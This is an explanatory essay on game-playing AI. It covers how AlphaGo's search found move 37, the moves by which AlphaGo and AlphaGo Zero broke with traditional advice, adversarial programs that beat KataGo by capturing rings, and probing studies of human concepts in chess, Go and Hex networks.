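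score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after move a, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. P(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N is the total number of simulations from the position. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

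The bonus is larger for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. If the search ignores a move, the bonus for that move slowly grows, because N keeps rising while n(a) stays the same. With c = 5 and 100,000 simulations in total, √N is about 316, and the bonuses are as follows:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy network's favourite | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.016 |
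| An unlikely move, before any visit | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.158 |
| The same move after one visit | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.079 |
| The same move after nine visits | 0.0001 | 9 | 0.016 |

Before the search first visits the unlikely move, that move's bonus is ten times the favourite's. The search will try it next unless the favourite's average value is more than 0.142 (about seven percentage points in the chance of winning) above the value the program assumes for an untried move.

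One visit is not enough to get the move played. By the ninth visit, its bonus has fallen to the level of the favourite's, so the search will visit it many more times only if the positions after it have a higher average value than those after the favourite. If the values are the same, the rule divides the visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and the unlikely move gets about ten out of 100,000.

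A small advantage in value changes this. Suppose that the unlikely move keeps an average value 0.02 higher than the favourite's, or one percentage point in the chance of winning, and that no third move is close. The search will then spend almost all of its next 50,000 simulations on the unlikely move, which catches up with the favourite in visits and soon overtakes it. When the search ends, the program plays the most visited move. The prior mostly affects how early a move is explored, and with enough simulations the final choice depends on the values.

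Whether the search tries an unlikely move therefore depends heavily on the number of simulations. If all values are equal and the favourite receives half the visits, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit only after about 10,000 simulations. A search of 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used in training, would not normally try it.

### Which part of AlphaGo found the move

If the prior for move 37 really was close to 0.0001, the policy network did not find the move. The search had to try it despite this low prior, and the positions that followed had to receive better evaluations than those after other moves. In 2016 AlphaGo calculated these evaluations by combining the value network's output with the results of fast simulated games. Most likely, the value network detected something favourable in the resulting positions, and the search was large enough to reach them.

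Fan Hui's commentary fits this explanation. When he examined AlphaGo's data after the match, he saw that only a few moves earlier the program had been predicting that it would play somewhere else. It found move 37 only after White had played move 36. The selection rule may explain why. Before White played 36, the resulting position was one of many in the search and received only a share of the simulations. With 5,000 simulations and equal values, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would not have received any visits. Once White had played 36, every simulation started from that position.

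Wu doubts that deep search was important. He writes that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior of about 25% before any search. He adds that the position has no critical tactical sequence to solve. The possible continuations are fairly obvious, and the difficulty is judging whether the resulting shapes will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, which brute-force search does little to help with.

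This is good evidence that a network can recognise the move as promising without looking ahead. It is much weaker evidence about AlphaGo, because KataGo's policy network learned differently. Like AlphaGo Zero's, it is trained to imitate the search, so what the search discovers can later become part of the prior.

The cross-entropy term in AlphaGo Zero's training loss increases sharply when the network gives a very low prior probability to a move that the search favours. Suppose that the search gives 60% of its visits to a move with a prior of 0.0001. That move adds −0.6 × log(0.0001), or about 5.5, to the loss. If the network raises the prior to 0.25, the move adds only 0.83. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the priors at the start of each search during training, so that the program would sometimes try moves it would otherwise ignore. Over millions of games, the policy network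 can learn to propose immediately a move that once took a long search to find.

Wu's observation and the explanation based on AlphaGo's value network are therefore compatible. To find out what happened in 2016, researchers would need to run AlphaGo's networks on the position. They could check the prior of move 37, use the value network alone to compare the positions after every legal move, and see how the search's ranking of the move changed as the number of simulations grew. The pattern was already in the value network if that network ranked move 37 near the top without any search, but the look-ahead contributed more if the move rose to the top only after thousands of simulations. DeepMind has not released the networks, so outsiders must rely on Fan's description and on later programs.

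### The early 3-3 invasion

Move 37 depended on the details of one position, but AlphaGo also broke with human advice in common corner positions. Wu thinks professionals lost many of their games against AlphaGo Master in the opening. This later version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals. By modern programs' estimates, the human player was often in serious trouble by the end of the opening.

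One of the most important changes concerned the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of the corner. Players often begin by placing a stone on the 4-4 point. The opponent can then invade at 3-3 and take the corner, while the defender gets a wall of stones on the outside. Early in the game, the wall faces a nearly empty board and has a lot of influence, so players thought that invading then gave away too much.

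Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* how AlphaGo made the early invasion work. In the textbook sequence, the players then make exchanges that secure the invader's corner but also strengthen the wall outside. AlphaGo left these exchanges out. This made its corner slightly less secure, but it could still protect the stones by escaping along the side or finishing the sequence later. It took the territory and gave the opponent only moderate influence in return.

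The traditional advice may have been a good summary of what happened when the players completed the textbook sequence, but it depended on the invader completing it. AlphaGo's variation showed that the invader did not have to help the opponent finish the wall, even if players had been right about how strong the finished wall would be. Professionals can understand this quite easily once they have seen the variation, so the early 3-3 invasion is a poor example of a pattern that people cannot perceive.

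### When a rule has exceptions

Baker and Fan discuss another proverb, which warns that the second line brings only defeat. In one game AlphaGo played six stones along the second line. They surrounded only four points of territory and made White stronger on the outside, but they also kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo then gradually reduced White's influence from above and below. The proverb describes the usual exchange of a little territory for a lot of influence. It does not account for whether the stones serve another purpose, or whether the opponent will be able to use the influence.

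The *Magic Sword*, a famously complicated family of joseki, involves a similar exception. AlphaGo often chose a variation that took territory but gave the opponent a powerful-looking wall. Most players would have rejected the variation because of the wall, but Baker and Fan explain that the wall was worth less than it appeared and could become a target if its owner did not reinforce it. Here AlphaGo did challenge the usual judgement of a shape, though still for a reason that players can follow.

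A rule can have real exceptions and still be the best advice for someone who cannot recognise them. Suppose a rule forbids a kind of move that loses three points in 95 positions out of 100 and gains two points in the other five. Always making the move loses an average of 2.75 points per position, while never making it misses an average gain of only 0.1 points. Only a player who can distinguish the five positions from the 95 should break the rule. A network trained on millions of games might learn a feature that makes this distinction, while people continue to rely on the rule because they have no equivalent feature.

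Fan Hui's explanation of move 37 suggests why that position was an exception. The shoulder hit helped White make territory on the right, but White was already there, so a black invasion would not have been worth much. Black therefore gave up less than the usual count suggests. In exchange, the new stone worked with Black's stones on the lower side to create potential across the centre. Fan also links the move to another piece of traditional advice, an old saying that beginners play in the corners, average players on the sides and masters in the centre.

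Wu is sceptical of explanations like this. He thinks the move depends on a general feeling for which positions are preferable, and that it would be hard for an explanation to do more than satisfy people's curiosity. The person who started *what was so great about move 37* wanted an explanation that would let a reader look at several similar boards, pick out the ones where a move like 37 is good, and say where to play it. Fan's explanation could be tested on that task. If players who had studied it did better than equally strong players who had not, it would have captured at least part of what makes the move work. If they did no better, it would probably be just a plausible story about one position.

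### What AlphaGo Zero found without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its unusual moves cannot have been variations on games it had copied, as AlphaGo's might have been. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalls that AlphaGo Zero discarded some of the human joseki it had rediscovered in favour of its own.

Silver and colleagues recorded part of this process in the original paper. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often included a weak move. By 47 hours, its most frequent sequence was a 3-3 invasion that was also common among professionals. Later it found a new variation and played it more often. Reviewing one of its games for the American Go E-Journal, Redmond observed that the program often played at the 3-3 points. It took territory early and then reduced the large areas that its opponent was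 trying to build.

Both programs therefore came to favour 3-3 invasions, even though only AlphaGo had learned from people. This makes it less likely that the preference was an accident of AlphaGo's human training data. The two results are only partly independent, because the same team built both programs with similar networks and search methods.

A joseki that AlphaGo Zero abandoned was not necessarily bad. As the search example showed, a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning can move most of the visits from one move to another. The training games then contain more of the preferred move, and the policy network learns to suggest it more often. A joseki only slightly worse than its replacement could therefore nearly disappear from the program's games. For most human players, such a difference would matter much less than their later mistakes.

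AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, and was still poor at them when it was already discovering sophisticated corner sequences. Every club player can read a ladder. A teacher can explain the principle to a beginner in a few minutes, and the beginner can then follow the zigzag by eye, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to learn it from game results and its own searches.

Strong players may also know more than the programs in some other areas. In Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*, Redmond discusses 55 games that an earlier version of AlphaGo played against itself. He found many of its moves, especially in the opening, extremely hard to explain. He also suspected that people might still respond better in a few joseki that they had analysed for generations. The games do not show whether he was right, because both copies of AlphaGo seemed to avoid those sequences.

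## When the network's pattern is wrong

A strong program's judgement is not always better than a person's. The commentators who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake were wrong, but AlphaGo did make an error later in the match, which led to Lee Sedol's one win. Researchers later trained a program to find such errors in KataGo, and it found one that beginners can see.

### The warning against second-guessing AlphaGo

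In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Future of Life Institute, 2016), written mostly between AlphaGo's second and third wins, the AI theorist argued for trusting the program. He thought people could not tell where AlphaGo's play fell short, though he did not claim it was perfect. If a professional prefers move X and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, the professional has probably overrated X or underrated Y. He compared such critics to an investor who thinks he can spot a profitable pattern in stock prices by eye. Market prices are sometimes wrong, but the investor has probably not found an error in them.

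The argument has an exception. If someone could predict a systematic difference between the moves AlphaGo plays and the moves that win, they would have found a real flaw in its play.

Lee won the fourth game the next day. His move 78 wedged a white stone between black stones in the centre. Demis Hassabis posted during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. Its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning then, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo had given move 78 a very low probability of being played by a human, which may explain why its search had not prepared for it. That cannot explain the bad reply, because by then the stone was on the board and every simulation started from it, so the program must have been evaluating the positions that followed incorrectly.

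Yudkowsky added a note saying that this loss at least partly invalidated his commentary. He now described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He still applied his original argument to chess, where programs had passed this stage years earlier.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

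Ordinary matches are a slow way to find bugs, because human opponents try to play well and play few games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo.

This attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, whereas a network in self-play learns from both players' turns. Its tree search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

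The attacker's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and started with random weights. It would have lost every game against the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore began with an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker won more than half its games. They then increased KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 simulations per move. The process took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

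An earlier attacker had exploited a technicality. It induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and trained a new attacker against the modified program. The new attacker won by capturing large groups that formed a closed ring. It also worked against KataGo without the modification:

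| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 simulations. Ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

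The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level. KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, yet novices beat the attacker. General playing strength cannot explain these results, so the attacker must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

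### A group in the shape of a ring

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which the attacker plays White and KataGo uses 1,600 simulations. White opens so poorly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of connected stones, and from move 74 White slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves until move 189 and win by a huge margin, but it does not, and White captures the ring.

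In the games KataGo loses this way, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

A beginner can see the danger because a ring is checked in the same way as any other group. The player counts its liberties, going round the ring once, and checks whether it can capture any of the enemy stones next to it. The stones inside the ring usually have few liberties and no means of defence, so Black can capture them before White captures the ring. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for a few months, or even less, might find the saving moves.

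KataGo's input includes some liberty counts, so a lack of information does not fully explain the failure. David Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information passes round the ring, which would make the group seem to have far more liberties than it does and therefore look safe.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ring itself caused the misjudgement, since these positions are strange in other ways. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves and the status of every group the same. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, which is strong evidence that the closed ring causes the misjudgement.

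### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records. He would build a small group for the bot to surround, surround the bot's stones in turn, and make the capture certain before the bot defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot then available on KGS. A program had discovered the strategy he used, but he had no help from a computer while he played. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost any opponent. In separate games he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

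A poster in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thought that the KataGo bots on KGS had not yet received a fix that was in development. If so, the 14–1 result was against a version that still had the original flaw. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, which are also strong Go programs.

The attack also differs from the pixel changes that fool image networks because people can use it. It works from many positions, and the ring is visible throughout.

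### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions Wu had chosen, in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and its win rate rose to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. The attacker still captured rings, but in one sample game the ring was on the side of the board instead of in the corner.

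In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks with more of this training and tried two other defences. They trained new attackers against each.

| Defended network | Attack | Defender's simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
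| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which does not need a ring. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, and then tries to recapture. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker can then take a key point and revive a dead group.

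A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, suggested that the network makes this mistake because similar shapes are fairly common in normal games, where the superko rule hardly ever matters and the gift does no harm. The network's predictions did not change when the developer switched to a different superko rule. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception, much as a player might apply a proverb too widely.

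For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. Attack games made up 18% of the network's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The defence made attacks harder, and the final network beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had not faced any of the intermediate networks. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

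*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, shows that the fresh attacker begins by inducing the network to form bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. Players usually consider this shape efficient because the connection is so strong. Here the joints come before a large ring that the attacker can capture.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. Convolutional layers pass information only between nearby points, which seemed a plausible cause of the trouble with rings. A transformer can combine information from distant points within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play and estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 simulations per move. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations per move.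 After further training, the attacker won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536.

This last attacker had used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer, but its success shows that a network without convolutional layers has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a network plays only against an opponent that chooses moves in the same way, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

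The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 still lose to such attacks. The earlier repairs are not encouraging. Wu added positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May network still lost to another version of the ring.

KataGo remains a standard research tool. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its predictions to measure tension on the board and finds the measure stable between 20 and 200 simulations per move. Comparing simulation counts is a sensible check for random variation, but it could not detect an error that persists at ten million simulations.

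### A missing concept or a rare failure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw Pelrine's victory as confirmation of an old suspicion. In *David beats Go-liath*, he wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on massive data without real depth. He argued that "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers, not to conceptual depth. On this view, a network might lack even the basic concept of a connected group with a certain number of liberties, and have only a substitute that works on familiar shapes. Tseng and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily.

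The KataGo developer's comment on *Beyond the Board* supports a more modest explanation, which is that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. Rings also vary in many ways, including their size, whether they have an eye, and how many liberties each group has. What the network learns about ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to these cases.

A network can play very well and still fail in rare positions. Suppose a ring decides one normal game in 10,000. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Fixing the flaw would also barely lower the average training error, as with the earlier one-in-a-thousand pattern. But an attacker that can produce a ring in nearly every game would beat KataGo almost every time.

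The disagreement is partly about what it takes to have a concept. KataGo has the concept of a group in danger if reliable use in normal games is enough, but not if the concept must be applied correctly to any shape, because closing a ring with one stone can change KataGo's judgement. Marcus's reading fits the failed repairs particularly well. KataGo apparently needed new examples when the ring was longer or the group inside it was smaller, while a person who understands why one ring is in danger doesn't need them.

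The attacks work by steering the game into positions that rarely occur otherwise, so they do not show that the network's other judgements are unreliable. Move 37 was played in an ordinary game between strong opponents, and KataGo beats professionals in a wide range of positions, which is good evidence that it judges most such games well.

### Telling a true pattern from a false one

More search can expose a false judgement. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. When they reran the search from these positions, KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten at 50,000 simulations and in eight at 500,000.

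But a judgement that deeper search does not change may still be wrong. Attackers trained against deeper search set longer traps. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. The search uses the same value network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it repeats the original error unless a line of play gets close to the capture.

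When a game is played out, the rules determine who has won, so people can check the network's estimate without understanding the network. In 250 games against the attacker that exploited passing, KataGo's network without search estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of the games.

The choice of players still matters. Wang and colleagues constructed a position that Black can always win by a simple method. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time, so an estimate based on those games would give Black a 60% chance in a position that is a certain win.

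A better test uses opponents unlike those in training. A second strong program may not be different enough, since Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, also trained by self-play, have the same weakness with rings. Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an observer who knows how the game will go chooses a point for a human player of ordinary skill to take over from the program. The program fails if that person, without knowing what comes next, would consistently and deliberately do much better. KataGo fails this test when a ring is in danger, because an amateur would capture the stones inside.

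Researchers could test move 37 in a similar way. They could start games from the position after the move, train an attacker to play White against a strong program, and have professionals try as well. If White consistently did much better than the program estimated, the move would look like an error. If every attempt failed, confidence in the move should rise, but only in proportion to how hard the attackers had tried. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with rings before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

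## Testing a network for concepts that people already have

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether it has a feature for ladders in Go or king safety in chess. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a human concept from the activations.

### How a probe works

Researchers first collect positions and label each one with the value of the concept, for example 1 if the player to move has two bishops and 0 if not. They run every position through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations of one layer. They then fit the probe to most of these positions and score its predictions on the rest.

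A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations z, with weights w and a constant b:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For a yes-or-no concept, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this total into a probability. The weights form a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space that stands for the concept. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probe's estimate.

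Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful probe could work out for itself, from the positions of the pieces, whether a king is in check. Its success would then reveal little about the network.

The board already contains all the information about the position, so a layer can't add any. It can only make the information easier to extract, much as decrypting a file makes it readable. A probe's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a probe on the raw board. A linear probe on the raw board can count pieces, because it only has to add up a weight for each piece. It does badly at detecting check, which depends on where two pieces stand relative to each other and on what is between them. If a probe on a middle layer detects check much better, the network has already done part of the computation needed to detect it.

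This comparison is especially important for KataGo. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's input already marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. A probe that finds ladders in a later layer may only be finding information copied from the input.

A second comparison uses an untrained network with random weights. Even a random layer turns the board into many more numbers, and some of them may happen to make the concept easier to predict.

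### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues applied this method to a network that had learned chess entirely from self-play. They took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function adds up scores that programmers wrote for features such as material, king safety and mobility. A longer 2021 version of the paper lists 93 concepts from Stockfish and 116 that the team programmed itself, such as pins, forks and isolated pawns.

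The positions came from 100,000 human games. For most concepts, the team trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. It fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so the fitting penalised large weights, which pushed most weights to zero.

For concepts with a numerical value c, the score was

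r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board, on the untrained network, and on the network in training until about 32,000 steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off at around layer 10. Probes for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, reached an r² above 0.75 at layer 10 from 64,000 steps on. Accuracy for one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, kept rising through all the layers, so the network seems to look ahead a little before any search begins.

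This is the main evidence against the view that self-taught networks share little with people. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, its training loss did not reward human concepts, and the comparisons show that the probes alone did not produce the results. A second training run developed the concepts in a very similar way. The team tested the network only on positions from human games, so that changes in AlphaZero's style of play could not affect the scores. The results may therefore not carry over to positions typical of AlphaZero's own play.

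### What the chess probes could not predict

Some concepts were almost impossible to predict from any layer. Many of these were about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as their own bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is at least partly a limitation of the probes. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe for a pawn concept has to combine information from many squares, and the penalty on the probe's weights discourages that.

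Other concepts became readable in early layers and then less readable in later ones. In well-trained networks this happened to Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces). The later layers may discard these quantities after using them, or store them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Stockfish's score for threats was also easier to predict partway through training than at the end, so AlphaZero may have moved towards the human formula and then away from it.

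A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe trained to copy Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. These errors showed a difference between the two programs. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to account for such captures, because Stockfish's search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

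### The order in which AlphaZero learned

The team also reversed the method and predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts. When the only inputs were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the fitted weights settled near the piece values in chess textbooks after 128,000 training steps. When the inputs were Stockfish's broader scores, material and space already had some influence at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered much more from 32,000 steps on.

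Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion from games between versions of the network, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 because it was better at evaluating material, and that the next improvement was mostly in king safety. Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they learn to judge an attack.

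AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by its entropy, in bits. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to a choice between 2ᴴ equally likely moves. The untrained network gave all 20 legal moves about the same probability, which is 4.32 bits. After a million training steps the average was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 have an entropy of 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four moves.

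The comparison is loose. Only 135 of the human games date from before 1800, and the record is mostly expert play, whereas AlphaZero's includes games from before it played well. Its training games also contain random noise, which keeps unusual first moves in use.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero also disagreed with each other about chess openings. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many players now consider equally good. One is the Berlin Defence, which players long thought slightly inferior and which Kramnik made popular. Two runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and two others gave almost as high a probability to the other reply. A network's strong preference for one opening, or for one joseki in Go, is therefore weak evidence that the alternative is worse. The concepts that the team probed in a second run had developed much more consistently than these preferences.

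### Go terms from players' comments

Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's list of scores, so Tomlin and colleagues took most of their labels from written comments on games. For two decades, volunteers on a site called the Go Teaching Ladder had reviewed weaker players' games move by move. They collected about 10,000 of these reviewed games. The 9,524 played on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

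The researchers recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained. They then trained probes to predict the terms from the activations that two policy networks produced for the corresponding position. One network had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played at about the level of a good club player. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play and is far stronger. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

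| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | established corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Eye | enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Aji | lingering possibilities | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
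| Shape | efficiency of an arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

As a control, Tomlin and colleagues tried to predict 60 ordinary words, such as "the" and "hope". The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than these words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

The low scores are hard to interpret because the labels are poor. Reviewers often mention things that did not happen in the game, and they leave out an obvious eye because both players can see it. The four concepts that the researchers defined with exact rules (walls, cuts, eyes and ladders) averaged 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms from comments. "Eye" scored only 0.67 in the imitation network, even though the probes detected actual eyes very well. The score of 0.62 for "shape" may therefore mainly reflect how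 hard it is to predict when a reviewer will mention it.

The high scores for pincers and joseki are also doubtful, because both belong to the opening and a probe could do well just by detecting that there are few stones on the board. The word "opponents", one of the controls, scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it tends to appear alongside certain Go terms. Comparing only positions with the same number of stones would show how much the stage of the game affects the scores.

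Differences between layers are better evidence that the networks compute some of the information the probes detect. The concepts with exact rules were easiest to read in early layers, as expected for patterns that simple checks of the board can identify. The terms from comments were generally easiest to read in middle and late layers. If the probes had relied only on the number of stones, they should have done about as well on the raw board.

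Ladders were the hardest of the four exact patterns to detect in both networks, which is consistent with AlphaGo Zero's difficulties with ladders in training. The probe detected them more accurately in ELF OpenGo than in the imitation network, which often misplayed them, so in this case the probe's accuracy matched the quality of play.

The two networks' scores for different words had a correlation of 0.97. Both sets of probes used the same noisy comments, and a word that reviewers use unpredictably will get a low score in any network. The correlation could therefore be high even if imitation and self-play led to different concepts.

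### Concepts that a network has and does not use

Hex is simpler than Go and allows a stricter test. Players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested an AlphaZero-style program on a 9-by-9 board for nine patterns that Hex players teach. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other to connect the stones.

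The team generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, some containing it and some not. It also scrambled the boards by moving every cell to a new place, using the same random rearrangement each time. A scrambled board contains the same information but no longer makes sense as Hex. The researchers subtracted the probes' accuracy on the scrambled boards from their accuracy on the original ones. The difference was clear for most patterns, but not for two kinds of ladder. Probes found those easily even on scrambled boards, perhaps because ladders run along the edge and can take relatively few forms.

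Lovering and colleagues then tested whether the program could use the patterns, by building boards on which it had to complete the pattern correctly or lose. By the end of training, it could win with all the patterns that help to connect stones. The search found the right moves before the policy network did, and play usually began to improve before the probes did. This suggests that the search finds the patterns and the network learns them by imitating the search.

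Dead cells were an exception. A cell is dead if neither player can affect the result by filling it, and people learn not to waste moves there. The probes detected this concept less well, and at the end of training the program still played such moves in about a quarter of the tests. Its training rewards only winning, so a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward if the game is already decided. The network therefore only weakly represents a concept that is correct and useful to people. Go programs trained on wins and losses give away points when they are ahead for the same reason.

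A network may lack a concept for reasons that are harder to understand. For *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero-style programs on a version of four-in-a-row that psychologists use to study planning. The eight best programs were all stronger than the best human player in the comparison. Probes found a feature for three in a row, but not for two in a row, which human players also use. The programs failed 45% of 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. In one example, the program blocked its opponent when it should have been building threats.

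Accuracy on the puzzles improved by 13% when the researchers added a formula with human features, including two in a row, to the network's policy and value outputs. This makes it more plausible that the network lacked something useful, but the formula contained other features too, so the missing one may not have been two in a row. The probe's negative result is also inconclusive because, as *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) points out, a network may store its knowledge in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Testing a slightly more flexible probe, with the same comparison against the raw board, would help show whether the network lacks the feature or the linear probe failed to detect it.

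### Do human concepts fade in the later layers?

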